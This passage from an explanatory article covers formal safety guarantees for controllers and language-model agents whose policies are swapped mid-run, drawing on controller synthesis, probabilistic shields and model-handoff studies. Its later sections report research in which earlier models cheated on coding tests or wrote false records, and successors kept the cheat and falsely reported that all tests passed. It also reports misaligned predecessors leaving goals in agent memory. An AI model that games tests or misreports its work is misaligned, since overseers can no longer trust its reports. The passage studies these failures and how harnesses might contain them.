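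These measurements do not prove that the loop will always meet its deadlines. Lim and Clites call the system "functional" real-time because ordinary Linux offers no formal guarantee, and a controller that takes too long to compute could miss the deadline on its own. They recommend a separate hardware device that limits the motors if the operating system crashes.

Lim and Clites also do not prove that the new controllers are stable. LITHE switches as soon as the flag is set, whatever the arm is doing. The control loop could also check whether the current state lies in the new controller's region of attraction. A similar check took less than half a microsecond on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, so it would easily fit into the cycle. However, it requires a certified region for each new controller, and they computed none for the code that the language model wrote. Where no stability proof exists,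 Lim and Clites advise strict hardware limits on torque and speed.

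## What is the guarantee worth when the environment is only partly known?

When engineers know the environment only partly, the guarantee holds only as long as the environment does nothing the model leaves out. They can add more possible events to the model, but each one makes it harder for any controller to succeed. They can also estimate parts of the model from data, but then the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

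### A corridor that may stay blocked

The cart's synthesised update depends on a single drive from corridor C to B. If the hot swap happens while the loaded cart is in C, the new controller takes it to B under the old rules and adopts the new rules there. In the eight-state model, this drive always succeeds.

Suppose boxes sometimes fall across the corridor. The engineers now model a drive out of C as a command followed by one of two uncontrolled events: the cart arrives, or it is blocked and stays in C. The cart can retry any number of times, but the model does not ensure that the corridor ever clears.

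From "loaded in C", no controller can now guarantee that the update completes. Signalling startNew would immediately break the new ban on loaded carts in the corridor. Signalling stopOld first would break the default transition requirement, because neither set of rules would then be in force. Putting the parcel down would break the old rule. The controller can only keep trying to leave, and if every attempt fails, startNew never occurs.

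An update has to work from every state of the old controller, so this one state makes the whole problem unrealizable and the algorithm returns nothing, even though the cart's other positions cause no problems.

If the engineers leave the blockage out of the model, the synthesis succeeds and returns the same controller as before, with a proof that is valid for a cart that can always leave the corridor. Suppose the hot swap comes while the loaded cart is in C and boxes block its way. The controller commands the drive to B. In the eight-state model, the command and the arrival are one event, so the controller moves on to its state for "loaded at B", signals startNew and commands the put-down. The real cart is still in the corridor and drops its parcel there. It has broken both the new ban on loaded carts in C and the rule that parcels go down only at B.

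### What carries over from the model to the world

A safety proof carries over to the real system if the model can match every step the real environment can take, and the real environment accepts every command the controller gives. The model must therefore include everything the real environment can do, but it may also include behaviour that never occurs. The first condition is called simulation, and *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2014) uses it to rank models of the same environment.

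Adding behaviour has a cost, as the blocked corridor shows. D'Ippolito and colleagues write that "very little can be guaranteed in a world where 'everything' can go wrong". Engineers can make the problem realizable again by adding an assumption. According to the survey *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), specifications in this field take the form "if the environment behaves like this, the system achieves that". For the cart after the hot swap, this could be

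□◇¬Blocked → ◇startNew

where the fluent Blocked goes on when an attempt to leave fails and off when the cart arrives somewhere. The synthesis succeeds with this formula. However, an implication is true whenever its first part is false. If nobody ever moves the boxes, the formula holds although the new rules never begin. Zudaire and colleagues rely on a similar assumption in their fire-lookout test, namely that the drone eventually reaches its next location.

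### Models with possible and required behaviour

Sometimes the engineers don't know whether an event can happen. They can record this in a modal transition system, which has required arrows that exist in every environment that fits the description, and possible arrows that may or may not exist. For the cart, arriving at B would be a required arrow and finding the way blocked would be a possible one.

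D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2012) ask in *The modal transition system control problem* whether a controller exists for all, some or none of the environments that fit such a description. If the answer is "none", no controller can achieve the goals, however the open questions are resolved. If it is "all", the goals are achievable in each environment, although different environments may need different controllers. For the cart's update, the answer is "some", because the update is realizable if the corridor never blocks and unrealizable if it can stay blocked, so the engineers have to find out about the boxes. The problem is in the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis. *Controllability in partial and uncertain environments* extends the method to nondeterministic models.

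The agent can also learn about its environment while it runs. In *Control and discovery of environment behaviour*, Keegan, Braberman and colleagues describe a strategy that explores an unknown environment and always ends by either achieving the goals or correctly concluding that no controller could guarantee them. They reject the simpler plan of exploring everything before computing a controller, because the environment may never show all its behaviour.

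A loaded cart in the corridor would need to try leaving only once. If it gets out, it can complete the update. If the way is blocked, the possible event is real. The cart can then correctly report that nobody can guarantee the update, but it remains in the corridor with its parcel.

### Weaker promises for weaker assumptions

D'Ippolito and colleagues (2014) prepare for broken assumptions by stacking several models, each with its own goal and controller. Their example is a warehouse robot that moves between a pick-up point in the east, a sunken middle and a delivery point in the west. The robot can sense whether it has succeeded in picking up or putting down, but not where it is.

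| Tier | What the engineers assume | What the controller guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Every move ends where it should | The robot picks up and delivers a product within a fixed number of commands |
| 2 | A move may fall short or overshoot, but never goes the wrong way | The robot never tries to pick up at the delivery point or put down at the pick-up point |
| 1 | A move may end anywhere, and picking up and putting down may fail | The robot never picks up with its hands full or puts down with them empty |
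| 0 | Anything may happen | Nothing |

All the controllers run at the same time, and the highest working tier chooses the commands. When an event violates a tier's model, the software disables that tier and the one below takes over. The switch needs no separate transition because a controller may only give commands that every controller below it would also allow. D'Ippolito and colleagues prove that if the environment behaves as tier i's model allows, all the guarantees up to tier i hold. The proof assumes that the software always reacts faster than the environment changes.

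In a simulation of the worst of the three environments, the robot started at the delivery point and tried twice to move east, but both times it ended up where it had started. The tier 3 controller could not sense this and commanded a pick-up, which failed. The tier 3 model rules out such a failure at the pick-up point, so the software dropped to tier 2. By then, the robot had tried to pick up a product at the delivery point, which the tier 2 rule forbids. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only the tier 1 rule in that environment.

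The software may later try to restore tier 3. Since it has lost track of the robot's position, it computes a controller that works from every position the robot might be in. This controller may first have the robot put something down, because whether that succeeds reveals where the robot is.

For the cart, the top tier could be the eight-state model, extended with a separate event for arrival, and could guarantee the complete update. The tier below would include the blockage and guarantee only that the cart puts parcels down at B. When the cart finds its way blocked, the software would switch to the lower tier, and the cart would keep its parcel and keep trying to leave. The owners would lose the guarantee that the new rules eventually take effect, but the old rule would remain in force.

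The tiers help only with trouble the engineers anticipated, since tier 0 covers everything else and guarantees nothing. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior* (Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to automated planning, because a model of a planning problem "is never complete".

### Detecting a broken assumption

Software can detect a broken assumption only if a finite run can break it. One such assumption is that a move east from the delivery point ends in the middle. No finite run can break the liveness assumption that the way out of the corridor eventually clears, because it could still clear later. The engineers could instead assume that the way clears within ten attempts, which a monitor can check, and prepare a plan in case it doesn't.

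The software on Zudaire and colleagues' drone switches to a preset fallback controller if an event arrives that the running controller does not allow for in its current state. This works even for events that nobody expected, as long as the software registers them. It would not have helped the cart with the eight-state model, because the cart's failed drive produces no event. Zudaire and colleagues offer no proof for the switch itself. Such a proof would have to cover every state the drone might be in after an event that the model excludes.

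People can also correct the model during the run. For the mapping plane with the draining battery, Zudaire and colleagues had in mind a monitor that compares consumption with a prediction and warns the operators on the ground. The operators then update the mission to cover a smaller area, with a new proof under the corrected assumptions. This restores the full guarantee, but only after they have understood what went wrong.

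### Estimating the model from data

Most shielding methods assume a complete model of everything that matters for safety, according to *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which calls this a strong assumption. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) still makes it, but other recent work estimates the model from data.

The usual model for this is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. Engineers can estimate such a probability by trying the action n times and counting the outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of this estimate. The chance that the observed frequency is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If the engineers want this chance to be at most δ, they need

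n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. With δ = 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

| Permitted error ε | Samples for one state and action |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 |
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | About 1.84 million |

Each tenfold gain in precision requires a hundred times as many samples, while higher confidence requires far fewer extra samples. The cart's model has 21 combinations of a state and an action, and each action may work or fail, so the engineers have to estimate 21 probabilities. If they want all 21 estimates to be within 0.01 with 95% confidence, they can allow each a δ of 0.05/21. This raises the requirement from 18,445 to about 33,700 samples per estimate, or roughly 707,000 in all. At a minute per trial, this would take sixteen months of continuous testing.

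An interval Markov decision process stores a range for each probability instead of a single estimate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a shield can use these ranges. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the engineers tolerate 20%. An optimistic shield uses 10% and allows the action. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks it, and only this kind of shield supports a guarantee.

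In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a robust shield that limits the risk of breaking the rules over an entire run. The shield starts with a risk budget, such as 5%, and tracks how much is left. Suppose 5% remains, and an action has at most a 10% chance of leading to a state where even the best strategy carries a 30% risk, and otherwise leads to a state with a 1% risk. The worst-case risk is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%, so the shield allows the action. With fewer samples, the upper limit on the chance of reaching the riskier state might be 20% instead of 10%. The worst-case risk would then be 6.8%, and the shield would block the action.

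The guarantee depends on the true probabilities lying within the estimated ranges. If they do, every policy behind the shield breaks the rules with a probability of at most 5%. But if the ranges have 95% confidence, for example, up to one data set in twenty may produce a shield whose limit is wrong, and nobody can tell from the data whether this has happened.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid task and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. Their shields met the required safety level throughout, while shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often missed it when samples were few. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, so the measurements are coarse. A policy that breaks the rules in one run out of twenty has a 46% chance of showing no violations in 15 runs. With too few samples, the probability ranges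 in some tasks were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

The policy behind such a shield can change at any time, as with a known model, provided that the software keeps its record of the remaining risk budget through the swap. If the software reset the budget to 5% at each swap, ten such allowances could add up to a 40% risk.

### Events that never appeared in the data

Samples alone cannot prove that an event is impossible. If the cart drives through the corridor 18,445 times without meeting a blockage, the exact confidence interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use still includes blockage rates of up to about one in 5,000 trips. So the omitted event described at the beginning of this section is also a problem for learned models.

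Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe two ways around this problem. Engineers can list the possible transitions themselves and estimate only the probabilities, as Brorholt and colleagues do. Or they can assume that every possible event has at least some minimum probability, such as one in a thousand. Then 18,445 clear trips are enough to rule out a blockage with 95% confidence. But if boxes actually fall once in 10,000 trips, the assumption is false, and there is a 16% chance that the engineers see no blockage in those trips and wrongly conclude that the corridor is always clear. Both solutions assume less than the exact probabilities, but somebody still has to justify the assumption without the data.

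### Why the bounds weaken over long runs

Many guarantees limit the risk of each step. If the agent stays safe with probability at least p at each step, it stays safe for H steps with probability at least p^H.

| Guaranteed safety per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

These are lower limits, so the agent may be much safer in practice, but a guarantee of 0.004% is useless. Anisimov and colleagues raise a similar objection to SPoRt, another method for updating policies safely, because its upper limit on risk grows with the length of a run until it is meaningless.

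Looking further ahead can make a shield safer, but it can also reduce the agent's reward. Brorholt and colleagues' shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for a set number of steps with at least 95% probability. It ignores the risk the agent has already taken, so the agent can take up to a 5% risk again at every step. In one test, the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long, and the more rewarding road carries a risk of accidents. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the trained policy took the risky road and had an accident in 40.1% of runs. At 100 steps or more, it always took the safe road. In another test, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, extending the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced crashes from 47.1% to 1.5% of runs, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

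The budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does not decay in this way, because it covers the whole run from the start. But if every strategy carries some risk at each step, the total risk over a long run exceeds any small budget, and the engineers cannot build the shield in the first place.

### When the environment or the policy changes

A learned model describes the environment its data came from. If the cart's wheels wear down and a move that failed once in 100 attempts now fails once in 20, the true failure probability may lie outside the estimated range. The 95% confidence no longer applies, because it was based on data collected before the wear.

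A new policy causes a different problem, because it may visit states that the old one avoided. Suppose a camera network misreads the cart's position 0.5% of the time in normal light and half the time in glare, and the old policy spends 1% of its time in glare. The network's average error rate is then about 1%. If the new policy spends half its time in glare, the average rises to about 25%, although neither the network nor the building has changed.

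Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish a change of policy from a change in the environment. Estimates made separately for each state remain valid when the policy changes, because the policy affects only how often each state occurs. Guarantees based on an average over the visited states need correction after such a change. These include guarantees from conformal prediction, a method that makes a network report a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability. A change in the environment, such as dirt on the lens, can also invalidate the estimates for individual states. Engineers who plan to replace a policy should therefore collect data for each state, including those the old policy rarely reached.

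The agent can collect this data while it works, but only by taking risks. Brorholt and colleagues recompute their shield every 1,000 runs from what the agent has experienced. At first, every action looks unsafe, so the shield allows only those closest to the least risky one. An agent that tried only permitted actions usually stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. In the standard version, the agent therefore ignored the shield in 5% of its steps and picked an action at random.

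Even then, a shield learned from experience can be less safe than one computed from the true model. In a test where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the learned shield allowed slightly riskier behaviour, and the final policy had a collision risk of 8.3%. The states along the first route the agent found had the most data and the narrowest ranges, so they looked safer than states it had barely tried. Only one of the three estimation methods in the study comes with a guarantee for a limited amount of data, and it sometimes needed more data than the agent collected.

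### When a network has to read the state from images

All the proofs so far assume that the controller or shield receives the true state. Many agents instead infer the state from camera images with a neural network. A proof over states then gives little assurance of safety, because the shield may use the list of permitted actions for a state the agent is not in.

Scarbro and Mangal assume that the engineers know exactly how the agent moves, but have to estimate from labelled images how often the network misreads each state. Their shield keeps a range for the probability of each state. Applied to the cart, one of their worked examples runs as follows. Before the camera's next report, the probability that the cart is empty lies between 40% and 60%. The network reports "empty" for 70% to 90% of empty carts and for 20% to 40% of loaded ones. If it now reports "empty", the lowest probability consistent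 with these ranges is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%

and the highest is 87%. If the engineers require 60% certainty before the cart may enter the corridor, the shield blocks the move, because the cart may be loaded with a probability of up to 46%.

The table shows results from 200 simulated runs in each of two tests. In the first, an aircraft must follow the centre line of a taxiway for 20 steps, using readings from a network with error rates taken from real images. In the second, an agent must avoid obstacles on a grid and receives only three different readings for 50 states. Each shield used whichever certainty threshold gave it the fewest failures. "Stuck" means the shield blocked every action.

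| Test | Shield | Failed | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | With ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% |
| Taxiing aircraft | With single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% |
| Grid with obstacles | With ranges | 6% | 80% |
| Grid with obstacles | With single estimates | 16% | 52% |

The shield's underlying rules allowed only actions certain to keep the agent safe if it read the state correctly, so the failures came from misreadings. The ranges reduced failures, but a quarter of the taxi runs still failed. The formal guarantee is even weaker, with only a 36% chance of 20 safe steps at a certainty threshold of 95%, the highest in the study. In a pole-balancing test where each reading almost identified the state, the agent completed at least about 97% of runs safely with every feasible shield. The full calculation with ranges was too slow for that test, which has 82 states, and for another with 344.

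### The dispute over world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes applying the same kind of proof to much more capable AI systems. Each system should come with a mathematical description of how its actions affect the world (the world model), a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. These correspond to the environment model, the rules and the soundness proof in controller synthesis. The proposal allows for several kinds of world model, ranked from no explicit model to provably sound simplifications of the laws of physics. ARIA, a British research funding agency, started a £59 million programme on similar lines called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple.

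Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats, such as an engineered virus, involve systems like the human body that nobody can model or measure in enough detail.

Because of the simulation property, a model can be adequate for a safety rule without being detailed, as long as it includes everything the environment can do. For the cart, an engineer can cover all the ways boxes might fall with the single event "blocked". This works because the cart can cause harm in only a few ways, which engineers can list. For an agent that gives medical advice or writes software, a model that allowed every possible reaction from the environment would probably leave the agent with no permitted action, and a narrower model would need evidence that each excluded reaction cannot happen.

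Later work has supplied small working examples. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, for example, combine a learned model, a specification and a proof. Alessandro Abate, who co-wrote the proposal, also worked on them. But the learned models discussed here have at most about 2,000 states, and each method requires engineers to know something beforehand, such as which transitions are possible or how the agent moves. The work therefore supports the proposal for narrow tasks with measurable states, but does not yet answer Dickson's objection about systems that nobody can list or measure.

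### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now write long formal proofs that pass a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. This makes it easier to prove that a controller meets its specification in a given model, and could make larger models and more complicated rules practical. It could also help engineers prove how models relate, for example that the cart's finite model covers every run of a detailed physical simulation.

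The error in the blocked corridor example was in the model, which the proof assumes is accurate. An easier proof would not have helped the cart, because the synthesis algorithm already produces a correct controller for the eight-state model without human effort, and a perfect prover would have confirmed the same result. If engineers prove that the finite model covers a physical simulation, they still need to know whether the simulation is accurate.

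AI systems may also help find omissions, for instance by suggesting that boxes could fall in the corridor. The engineers would then have to either include the event and accept that the update is unrealizable, or show that it cannot happen. They could show this by putting up a barrier that keeps boxes out, or by measuring how often the corridor is blocked. The measurement would take the same number of trips whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

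## Does the method carry over to agents built on language models?

Part of the method carries over. Engineers can prove that a language-model agent obeys rules about which actions it takes and in what order, because ordinary software carries out those actions and can block them. They cannot prove much about the model's own choices, and experiments from 2026 suggest that a new model often inherits the old one's mistakes when it takes over the work.

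A language-model agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to the outside world. At each step, the harness sends the model the context, a text containing the task and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with a message or with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as edit a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context to the model. To replace the model, the operator only has to make the harness send the next context to a different model.

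| Ingredient of dynamic update | The cart | A coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller's state | One of six states | The context, plus any notes in long-term memory |
| Environment's state | Position and load | Files, running programs, messages already sent |
| State mapping | A table from old states to new ones | The text the new model gets to read |
| Controlled events | Moves, pick-ups, put-downs | Tool calls and messages |
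| Uncontrolled events | The hot swap | The hot swap, results of tool calls, users' messages |
| Rules | Parcels go down only at B | "Test before you deploy", "Do not mislead the user" |
| Environment model | Eight states | No complete model exists |

### What the new model reads

A language model's context is mostly ordinary text that any other language model can read, unlike a recurrent network's hidden state, which another network can't interpret. The simplest state mapping therefore passes the context on unchanged. Experiments are needed to test whether this mapping is good, because nobody can compute what a language model will do with every possible text.

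Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through repairing real software faults. They paired a cheaper model with a stronger one from the same family, Claude or GPT, and made 58,000 runs with seven switching points. The new model always inherited the edited files, plus the old model's full record, a summary of it, or nothing more. The table gives the percentage of faults repaired.

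| Old → new model | Cheaper model alone | Stronger model alone | Full record | Old model's summary | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, cheaper → stronger | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT, cheaper → stronger | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude, stronger → cheaper | 54.6 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT, stronger → cheaper | 63.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 75.4 |

A stronger model that received the full record recovered 47% of the quality gap for Claude and 36% for GPT. Without the record, it recovered 64% for Claude and 84% for GPT. But a cheaper model taking over from a stronger one did worse without the record, so the best mapping depends on the direction of the swap.

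For the Claude pair, throwing away the cheaper model's work and starting again was even better. It cost $0.90 per task, against $1.61 for continuing with the full record, and repaired as many faults as the stronger model alone. This is like emptying the factory line before a change. It works because the harness can restore the original files, but an agent that has already paid an invoice cannot start again this way.

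In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on two other benchmarks. They gave the old record to the new model either in its context or as a searchable log file. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, the log file gave equal or better results in 11 of 12 comparisons. In one comparison, Kimi K3 solved 50.4% of tasks with the log file and 37.2% with the record in its context, compared with about 73% when it worked alone from the start.

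The timing of the swap also mattered, since a weaker model could often finish the job once a stronger one had produced a substantial draft and some test results. When Li and colleagues told the stronger models to hand over at such a point, Kimi K3 never did, GLM-5.3 did in 6 of 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in all 113. They therefore trained a separate detector to choose when to swap. This resembles the older methods that wait for a safe state before an update, except that the detector only predicts that the state is suitable.

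In *Handoff Debt* (2026), Qwen models that took over from other Qwen models needed 43% to 59% fewer steps when they had some account of the earlier work than when they had only the files. Success rates across the study improved less. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that which model replaces which can affect even a single reply in a conversation.

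### Old habits in a new model

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines why an inherited record can do harm. The agents worked through sequences of related tasks, such as buying several products that had to fit together, and the model changed once partway through. The paper defines a history transfer function, equivalent to the state mapping, that turns the stored history into the new model's context.

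To measure habits, they compared features such as the length of search queries. If a feature averages v_Y when the new model works from its own history, v_X when the old model does, and v when the new model works from the old one's history, the shift is

(v − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y)

A shift of 0 means the new model kept its own behaviour, and 1 means it behaved like the old model. If the new model normally writes four-word queries, the old one wrote ten-word queries, and the new one writes nine-word queries after the swap, the shift is 5/6, or about 0.83.

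The larger Qwen model normally mentions budgets and checks its purchases more often than the smaller one. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. Mistakes in the history don't fully explain such effects, because performance still changed in the same direction when Choi and colleagues compared only histories with identical successes and failures.

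Two other mappings reduced the transfer of habits in tests. One removed the old model's reasoning from the record, and the other replaced each session with a summary. The table gives the average percentage of the remaining tasks that the new model completed.

| Old → new model | Full record | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B → Qwen 27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen 4B → DeepSeek | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
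| Qwen 27B → Qwen 4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek → Qwen 4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Summaries helped the stronger models, but those models still did worse than if they had handled every session themselves. The weaker model lost about half its performance without the full record, perhaps because it lacked useful information about the task, the stronger model's example, or both. Choi and colleagues therefore propose a mapping that records which model wrote each part of the history. When a stronger model takes over, the mapping summarises only the weaker model's parts.

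Ganz et al. and Choi et al. measured performance and behaviour, not safety. The habits could matter for safety, since a model that checks its purchases less often may also check other things less often, but this link needs to be tested separately.

### Safe models that inherit unsafe work

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested how a new model takes over a session in which a weaker model has already misbehaved, for example by cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. The new model had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it. They counted only takeover tasks that the new model could solve alone.

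Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Takeover pass rates ranged from 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models passed at least 93% of the tests in which a teammate pressured them to take an unsafe shortcut.

Most of the failures came in coding, where the models failed 56 of 165 takeovers. In 44 of those failures, the cheat was still in the final code. In one task, the earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input so that the program would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 described the test as a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and left the faulty test failing. In a similar task where the earlier model had edited the test itself, Opus restored the test and Astra did not.

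These failures resemble the loaded cart in the corridor. The system is already breaking a rule at the moment of the swap, so the new policy must return it to an acceptable state as well as avoid adding violations of its own.

Wu and colleagues changed the mapping by showing the new model a list of the changes its predecessor had made to the files. This helped with one kind of cheat. Edited tests survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, but code written for special cases still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22.

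Other evidence is less direct. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave models from spring 2026 a history of three harmful actions and four options for the next one, two of them safe. With a neutral prompt, the Claude models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful option. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of the scenarios, or 47% on average when the options appeared in other orders. No model actually took over a task, and the options described how to put things right. In Wu and colleagues' tasks, the models had to work out the correction themselves and then carry it out, which may be why even strong models failed there.

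*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compares three models in the same persistent agent. Their compliance scores after the agent came under pressure differed by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points, and the smallest difference was within the noise. These small differences are reassuring, but average scores are weak evidence about how a model will behave in a particular inherited session. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that a well-behaved model can act on a goal that a deliberately misaligned predecessor left in the agent's memory, so replacing a misbehaving model does not by itself remove its influence.

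### Rules that the harness can enforce

The harness is a good place for a shield, because every tool call passes through it as a separate event that it can block. Suppose a coding agent may deploy a program, meaning put it into live use, only if the tests have passed since the last edit. The fluent Tested goes on when the tests pass and off with every edit, and the rule is

□(deploy → Tested)

The harness tracks Tested and blocks any call to deploy while Tested is off. The induction argument for shields then applies to any model, however it was trained, and to a hot swap at any moment. The environment model can be very simple. If it allows the tests to pass or fail at any time, it covers every result the real test program might report.

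The first of the proof's two conditions is that the harness stores Tested outside the conversation and keeps it through the swap. If the old model's summary includes the passing tests but omits a later edit, the new model may well try to deploy, but the harness will refuse.

Second, every deployment must go through the harness's check. Many coding agents have a tool that runs any command the model writes, and a script could deploy the program without the word "deploy" appearing in the command. If engineers give the deployment password only to the deploy tool, no other command can deploy anything.

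Synthesis becomes useful when the rules change while the agent is working. Suppose the company now requires a person's approval for any version in live use:

□(Live → Approved)

Live and Approved can combine in four ways. Three satisfy the new rule, and from those the new controller can signal startNew at once. In the fourth, an unapproved version is already live. The controller could ask for approval, but approval is an uncontrolled event that may never come. If the controller can always take the version offline, a working plan is to do so, signal startNew, and deploy again only if a person approves. The harness can carry out this plan without consulting a language model.

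Nahabedian and colleagues' workflow method would treat tool calls like office activities. A harness can refuse a bad deployment, but it cannot make a model write a good repair, just as the hospital software could not make a doctor examine a test result. A liveness requirement such as "every reported fault eventually gets a repair" therefore holds only under the assumption that the model eventually produces one.

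### Rules about meaning

This kind of enforcement can prevent only some of the inherited cheats. The engineers could stop the agent from changing the tests by making the test files read-only, because a change to a file is an event that software can detect. But a program with a special line for one faulty test passes its tests, so the harness would let the agent deploy it. Whether that line is a cheat depends on what the program is for, which no event in the harness records.

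Rules such as "Do not mislead the user" have the same problem. The harness can record that the agent sent a message, but not whether the message was true. Engineers could have another language model label each message and then write rules over the labels. The proof would then depend on the labels being correct, just as a proof about a robot depends on its camera network reading the state correctly. Wu and colleagues used language models to sort messages into short lists of categories, and when two people labelled 40 of those messages, they agreed with the models on 82.5%. The people may have been wrong in some of the disagreements, but a guarantee built on such labels would still be weak.

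Rules about consequences also need a model of the surroundings, so the dispute over world models applies fully to them. "Never delete a customer's only copy of a file" requires knowing what other copies exist, and "Never cause a customer a loss" requires a model of the customer's business.

### Controllers that language models write

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by having the language model write a controller instead of acting as one. The finished controller is explicit, so a program can check it regardless of how the model produced it.

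Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* with a simulated agent that must visit three places on a grid in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move slips sideways 30% of the time. The agent must reach each place with at least 80% probability and avoid the obstacle on each leg with at least 70% probability.

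The language model writes an ordered list of rules. A typical rule permits any move that brings the agent closer to its next goal, unless the move could slip into the obstacle's path. PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models, computes the lowest probability that each requirement holds if the agent follows the rules. If a requirement fails, the language model receives the result, the situations where runs most often go wrong, and the rule responsible, and writes a new list. In one case, the agent had only an 18.7% probability of avoiding the obstacle because a rule allowed moves that could slip into it. The language model added a condition to exclude such moves.

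The next table shows how often the controllers passed the check on maps that had played no part in writing or training them.

| Controller | Random maps | Maps with a set pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Rules by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91% | 89% |
| Rules by GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 68% |
| Rules by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, first attempt only | 76% | 43% |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | 77% | 60% |

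If no existing list passes on a new map and the language model cannot write one that does, the agent does not start. A failure of the language model can therefore delay the agent but not make it unsafe, as with the neural networks that only choose the order of a synthesis search. The language models did worse on Pac-Man, where the controller had to keep the risk of being caught below 56%. None of their lists passed for games of 50 or 100 moves, although at 50 moves even the best possible controller would only narrowly meet that limit.

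Arya and colleagues change controllers only between runs. A change during a run looks feasible, because the rules depend only on what the agent can currently observe, so there is no memory to transfer. PRISM would have to calculate from the agent's current position instead of the usual starting square and include the risk already taken. Checking a stored list of rules took a median of 2.7 seconds, and writing a new one took about 13 minutes. The guarantee also assumes that the model of the grid and its slips is exact. People wrote the vocabulary of conditions by hand.

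Without a check of this kind, a rewritten controller may easily be worse than the one it replaces. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise Python programs that play Atari games, and judged each version by its score. One revision raised the score in Pong from −8 to +18. But 28% of all episodes scored more than 25% below the one before, so keeping the best version found so far was important.

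### A policy with nothing to hand over

In *AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly replaces a running policy by rewriting its code as demand changes. The policy manages a cluster of processors that answers users' requests to language models, deciding when to reorganise the cluster and how to divide the work. In the paper's tests, the method improved performance by 34% on average over existing systems.

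The hot swap is easy because the policy consists of two pure functions, whose output depends only on their current input. Every few seconds, the system calls them with the current demand, the available processors and the current plan. A new version can take over at the next call, and the current plan stays in place until the new version changes it. The state mapping is trivial because the environment holds all the state and every version receives it in the same format.

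A language model is also a function of its input, but its input is a record written by the model it replaces, including that model's reasoning, mistakes and habits. Engineers could make the two cases more alike by storing important facts, such as which tests passed and which payments went out, in fixed fields outside the conversation. The new model would still need some explanation of why the work is in its current state.

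A policy that is easy to replace is not necessarily safe to replace. Jiang and colleagues score each candidate by replaying recent demand in a simulator and measuring only how long the work takes. The replay starts with no plan in place, whereas in live use the new version takes over from an existing plan. Giving a good policy a low score would do little harm in this system, but in a system with safety rules, a proof would have to cover this difference in starting states.

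### Staged release in place of a proof

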